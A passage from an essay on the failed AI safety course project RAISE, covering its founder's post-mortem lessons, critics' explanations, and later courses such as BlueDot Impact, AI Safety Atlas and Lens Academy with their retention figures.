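No revision followed. On 17 July, RAISE said that it had ended all its projects after reflecting on the criticism. Alfrink later dated the end to June, which means the consultancy lasted less than a month. He said he quit because he had run out of money, had come to think RAISE was less important than he had believed, and was tired. He had changed his mind about RAISE's importance partly because an insider told him that the field needed better research more than it needed more researchers.

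He published the post-mortem on 24 November 2019, two weeks after starting work as a software developer at a Dutch governmental bank.

### The materials and the web addresses

RAISE posted the prerequisites curriculum as nearly plain text, with a copy in a Google document, and kept the spring's lessons on Grasple. In the post-mortem, Alfrink invited anyone who wanted to reuse the material or resume production to get in touch. He planned to turn the project's Facebook group into a place for general discussion of how people enter AI safety, and looked for moderators.

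Both of the project's web addresses ended up with people close to it. RAISE's LessWrong profile lists its website as aisafety.info. That address now hosts a site that Miles started, with hundreds of answers to questions about the risk AI poses to humanity's survival, according to AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*. Volunteer developers built the site, as described in AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. There seems to be no public account of how the address changed hands, but Miles's work for RAISE makes a direct handover likely.

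AI Safety Camp now uses RAISE's older address, aisafety.camp, for its organisers' email. It probably took over the address after early 2019, when it still listed the longer address in its application to the LTFF.

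## Why it failed, according to its founder and its critics

Alfrink drew six lessons in the *RAISE post-mortem*. He addressed them to his former self and warned that other people's experience might differ.

### Alfrink's lessons

The founder's first lesson was not to rely on volunteers, since most of RAISE's had drifted away. He thought whether volunteers stayed would depend on the task and on what they got out of it, and RAISE had given them a hard task with a distant reward.

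The second was that would-be founders should start with capital, which for him included a network, knowledge of the field, experience running things, some savings and some evidence of their ability. Alfrink had begun with no dedicated co-founders, no connections to funders and little technical understanding of AI safety, and he now called the attempt "downright quixotic".

He also advised founders to plan their funding. In his view, founders who scramble to get by have not sorted out their funding, even if they never go broke. He thought they should have long periods without worrying about money, which RAISE never had. But this advice is hard for an unknown student to follow, because funders want to see work before they pay for a year of it. A smaller project would have been a more realistic solution.

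The fourth lesson was to consult insiders. A fairly successful AI safety researcher had told Alfrink that spending an hour to influence someone's next 100 hours is probably worthwhile if it might double their impact. If one in 20 of these hour-long conversations doubled the value of the next 100 hours, each would gain five hours' worth of work on average. Alfrink warned that insiders seem like an out-group, which makes it hard to respect them.

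RAISE did have contact with insiders, however. Researchers had readily advised it on which topics to cover, and Alfrink thanked several of them by name. But asking them about topics assumed that the course should exist, and he seems to have asked what version of RAISE they would support only after two funders had turned him down.

In his fifth lesson, Alfrink wrote that he had acted partly from a need to be relevant, which he thought everyone has to some extent. He advised his former self to satisfy that need separately from doing good, for example by organising meetups, which takes far fewer resources than founding a course. This admission partly supports Habryka's complaint in June that the team was trying to look as if it were working on the problem.

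Finally, Alfrink suggested that the best years of a career might have 100 times the impact of the median year. He expected his own best years to come in his forties, so he might do better to spend his twenties preparing. He called this an untested hypothesis. He first wrote "average", then changed it to "median" after a reader pointed out that 100 times the average was impossible. Even if someone does all their good in two years of a 50-year career, those years are only 25 times as good as the average year. Another reader thought the ratio to the median could easily be infinite, since many people probably do no good in more than half of their working years.

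Alfrink planned to spend the next five to ten years building capital and learning more about what needed doing, in case he founded something again. A reader warned him not to overcorrect, because motivation is hard to keep up for that long. The plan also depends on there being time to wait, and Alfrink had felt there wasn't when he started RAISE.

Besides the prediction he had heard about in Berkeley, Alfrink gave two reasons why the project had seemed a good idea. The first was that he had been naive about the work involved. As a student assistant, he had seen a professor and his assistants plan an entire course the day before it started, but that course already had a syllabus and a well-understood subject. The second was that RAISE was originally supposed to be simple and limited, and every step towards something bigger "felt logical at the time".

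### Four sceptics and an insider

In September 2019, more than two months before the post-mortem, Chris Leong posted *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* on the EA Forum. He wrote that the project had shut down because its study showed no significant improvement, and asked why some people had also doubted its goal.

Alfrink's reasons for quitting did not include the study, so his account does not support Leong's premise. The order of events also counts against Leong, because the team responded to the trial by planning another year of work and gave up only after readers criticised that plan.

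Habryka answered that the people involved did not seem to have done any alignment research, or to have the technical background they were trying to teach. He thought this led them to teach "the obvious things" instead of the useful ones. He had a good impression of Alfrink and thought the project had promise, but said few people had the skills to carry it out.

Alfrink conceded the point about expertise. It is less clear whether RAISE chose the wrong subjects. The prerequisites track fits Habryka's description, since it followed standard textbooks in the area its author knew best. But the 2019 lessons covered inverse reinforcement learning and iterated amplification, which the successful Cambridge course also taught two years later. The Cambridge course gave each topic only part of a week, and spent its first three weeks on what advanced AI might be like and how it could go wrong. RAISE had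 largely relied on its students' earlier reading to cover those questions.

Peter McCluskey expected the most valuable work to come from people who found new paradigms or asked questions nobody had thought of, and he doubted that a course could teach those skills. RAISE seemed to him to be producing typical MIRI researchers, when MIRI needed unusually good ones.

Richard Ngo, one of the people Alfrink thanked in the post-mortem, found this odd. He thought typical MIRI researchers were already unusually good compared with researchers in general, and asked whether McCluskey meant that a few more people of that standard would bring only minor benefits. McCluskey replied that he meant people who were good enough to look like a MIRI researcher but unlikely to be more productive than the average one. He had been feeling pessimistic about MIRI's hiring. If MIRI was in fact good at choosing applicants,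 he expected it would not hire RAISE's graduates.

Ngo's question still stands, because a new colleague who is as productive as the average member of a good team is a substantial gain. McCluskey's argument also requires that nearly all the value comes from a few exceptional people, and that those people will find their way into the field without help. The first assumption is plausible. But Alfrink had argued against the second in 2017, writing that the existing route favoured people who liked risk or had a good safety net, and neither of these makes anyone better at asking new questions. AI Safety Collab, which coordinates courses for local groups, estimates that about a quarter of participants in one of its rounds would not otherwise have taken part in any AI safety initiative. So courses do bring in some new people, though the estimate doesn't show whether any of them are exceptional.

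The insider who helped change Alfrink's mind had a related worry, telling the team that there was already a lot of low-quality research and that lowering the bar for a research-level understanding would not solve that. Alfrink probably gave this too much weight. RAISE wanted to make the same level of understanding easier to reach, and researchers who know the existing work well ought to do better research. The objection is stronger if the course would have taught people badly, or if experienced researchers would have had to spend scarce time sorting good newcomers from bad.

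BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the Cambridge course, takes the opposite view. Its *Startup studio* says that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and that 100,000 will be needed by 2030. BlueDot trains people for the field, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, 2,000 is 20 times RAISE's figure from early 2018, although the two counts may cover different jobs. Employers and funders have evidently found uses for many more people, whatever the average quality of their work.

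Rohin Shah, who summarised new research in his *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the goal of helping newcomers get up to speed, and said this accounted for much of the newsletter's value. He was less keen on courses in mathematics, because they already existed and because he thought mathematical thinking was useful for AI safety but mathematical knowledge mostly was not. By thinking he meant being able to prove Pythagoras's theorem from first principles rather than just knowing it, or working out, even without formulas, that outliers affect a mean more than a median. He guessed that even MIRI's kind of work needed less mathematical knowledge than people supposed.

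This objection applies only to part of the prerequisites track, because the track's early levels taught students to test arguments and write proofs. But the Cambridge course supports Shah's view of how much background a newcomer needs. Its optional introduction to machine learning took about two hours of reading and video, even for someone who had to start with basic statistics, while the first of RAISE's 20 levels could take ten hours. RAISE aimed to bring people to research level, though, and the Cambridge course offered an overview.

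Notes written at the time by a forum user called Larks suggested that the team was inexperienced for such a difficult project and that its roadmap was "poorly calibrated". This explanation fits what happened better than the others do, since the team had hoped to finish the whole course within two years but never finished the first unit. It also doesn't depend on any view about what AI safety needs, because a team can choose the right subject and still fail by planning far more work than it can do.

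### The Cambridge course

Alfrink came to a similar conclusion in November 2021, when he added a note to the post-mortem about the AGI Safety Fundamentals course in Cambridge, England. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) "They're simply using existing materials instead of creating their own", he wrote, explaining why that course was succeeding when his had not. This made the course "orders of magnitude easier" to produce and let the organisers concentrate on delivering it. He was surprised that money, time and senior staff had little to do with its success, and "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of using existing materials.

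The course began because newcomers to a local reading group could not follow the discussion and did not come back. In late 2020 Ngo, who had questioned McCluskey, offered to put together a curriculum for them. Ten leaders of AI safety groups tried it between January and March 2021, and he revised it. EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, then opened a summer round to anyone online. It expected about 50 applications and got more than 250, perhaps partly because many people were under lockdown. It accepted 168 participants and had 28 facilitators.

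Participants did about two hours of reading a week. For seven weeks they also met online for an hour and a half in facilitated groups of about five, and the organisers tried to group people with similar backgrounds. They could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on an optional project. About 120 people, or 71%, came to at least three-quarters of the discussions. Only 83 filled in the final survey, so the favourable comments may come mostly from people who enjoyed the course.

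Alfrink was right that reusing material saves work. RAISE released the whole track adapted from Christiano's posts within a month, whereas volunteers had needed three months to write the pilot lesson from scratch. The team was larger by 2019, but that can hardly explain all of the difference.

However, RAISE's prerequisites track also relied on existing textbooks, and it still ran late. More importantly, students took both tracks alone. In the Cambridge survey, many participants said that the weekly meetings had made them do the reading. Most either skipped the written exercises or did not find them very useful, largely because facilitators did not ask about them. Exercises were central to RAISE's lessons, and no one discussed those with students either. RAISE had a weekly study group much like the ones in Cambridge, but used it to write the course.

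The existing material had also improved. In *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), Ngo listed 23 dated main readings for weeks 1 to 7 of the early 2022 version. Ten were from 2020 or 2021, after RAISE had closed, and six more were from 2019. Ngo had written one of the ten himself, as well as an introduction to machine learning for the optional first week. RAISE could have put together a reading list in 2017, but most of these readings did not exist yet.

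Alfrink also posted his note under Ngo's announcement, and Ngo replied that he too was confused about why he had not thought of using existing readings when they discussed RAISE. His immediate reasons for using them were that other EA university programmes did so and that he had no time to write much. But he thought the important thing was to start with a specific group of people who have a problem and make the smallest product that solves it. He had asked himself what would have helped his past self most.

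Ngo's explanation is better than Alfrink's because it accounts for the choice of material. People who cannot follow a reading group need better readings in a better order, which someone can put together in weeks. RAISE started with a subject to cover and changed its intended students along the way.

### Later courses, 2022–2026

The Cambridge course became the main activity of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit founded in 2022 that says it has trained more than 5,000 people and raised $35 million. Its courses are free. In most, participants spend two to three hours a week reading and two hours in a discussion with about seven others and a facilitator. BlueDot still relies heavily on other people's work. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* (2026), Joshua Landes invited local groups to reuse its curricula but warned that BlueDot did not own many of the resources it linked to.

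Courses with regular groups keep far more of their participants than ordinary online courses. The table combines the Cambridge figure with figures from AI Safety Collab and from Jones's (2024) review of a BlueDot course, *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*.

| Course | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | Attended at least 75% of discussions | 71% |
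| BlueDot alignment course, March 2023 | Attended the last session before projects | 44% |
| BlueDot alignment course, March 2024 | Attended the last session before projects | 74% |
| AI Safety Collab, a round before 2025 | Completed the course | 63% |
| Typical eight-week online courses, according to Jones | Completed the course | 2–15% |

The measures differ, and courses that select their participants would probably keep more of them anyway, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the groups matter. Good readings also matter. In BlueDot's 2024 survey, 63% of responses named the resources and exercises among the most valuable parts of the course, and 50% named the discussions.

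These courses also had trouble finding good introductory material, the problem RAISE had wanted to solve. Jones reports that BlueDot wrote its own introduction to scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check) because it found no good alternative. Participants liked the article. BlueDot also asked for better introductions to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, after participants gave an existing one a low rating.

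The AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook from France, is the closest successor to RAISE's original plan. In an application on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, its writers argued that reading lists make students work too hard because one link often leads to several more and different papers use different names for the same idea. They reported that 90% of participants at the ML4Good boot camps preferred an early version of the book to BlueDot's materials. One of the writers had taught at those camps six times, which may have raised that figure but also gives reason to trust his judgement of what confuses students.

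AI Safety Collab chose the Atlas for the technical half of its 2025 programme, and AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* reports more than 1,000 students reached directly. So original material can succeed, but it takes a lot of work. The writers spent seven or eight months without funding to finish about half of the book. In a later appeal, Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, they estimated that improving one section takes at least 20 hours. The book has nine chapters of three to five sections each, so revising all of it once would take 540 to 900 hours, or roughly three to six months of full-time work. They had one full-time worker and saw a big risk that the book would go out of date faster than they could revise it by hand. RAISE would have faced the same problem if it had finished its course.

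The Atlas also had an advantage over RAISE, which wrote most of its material before it had any students. Universities, boot camps and local groups were already running courses and could give the Atlas to their students, who rated every chapter. Newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for older ones, which suggests that the writers were learning from the feedback.

Lens Academy, a non-profit that teaches about the risks of superintelligence, resembles RAISE more in its circumstances. Its founder, Luc Brinkman, had been in the field only since summer 2025 when he advertised for a co-founder, and he relied on volunteers. But he had early funding and took advice on strategy from people with at least five years in the AI safety community. The volunteers lead weekly discussions, which is easier to keep up than writing lessons because there is a fixed time and a group that expects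 them to turn up. This fits Alfrink's caveat that whether volunteers work out depends on the task.

Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* (2026) reports that the team still found "very few good, easily understandable resources" for most of what it wanted to teach. The team built its introductory course around an existing popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rather than writing a textbook, and added exercises, an AI tutor and group meetings. One participant wrote in *Reflections on Lens Academy* that having a single book gave the course a clear backbone, and that a weekly check-in with another student made it easier to keep going. The founder replied that the other courses still used dozens of separate resources. Lens Academy's first trial had only 20 students, so it is too early to tell how well its approach works.
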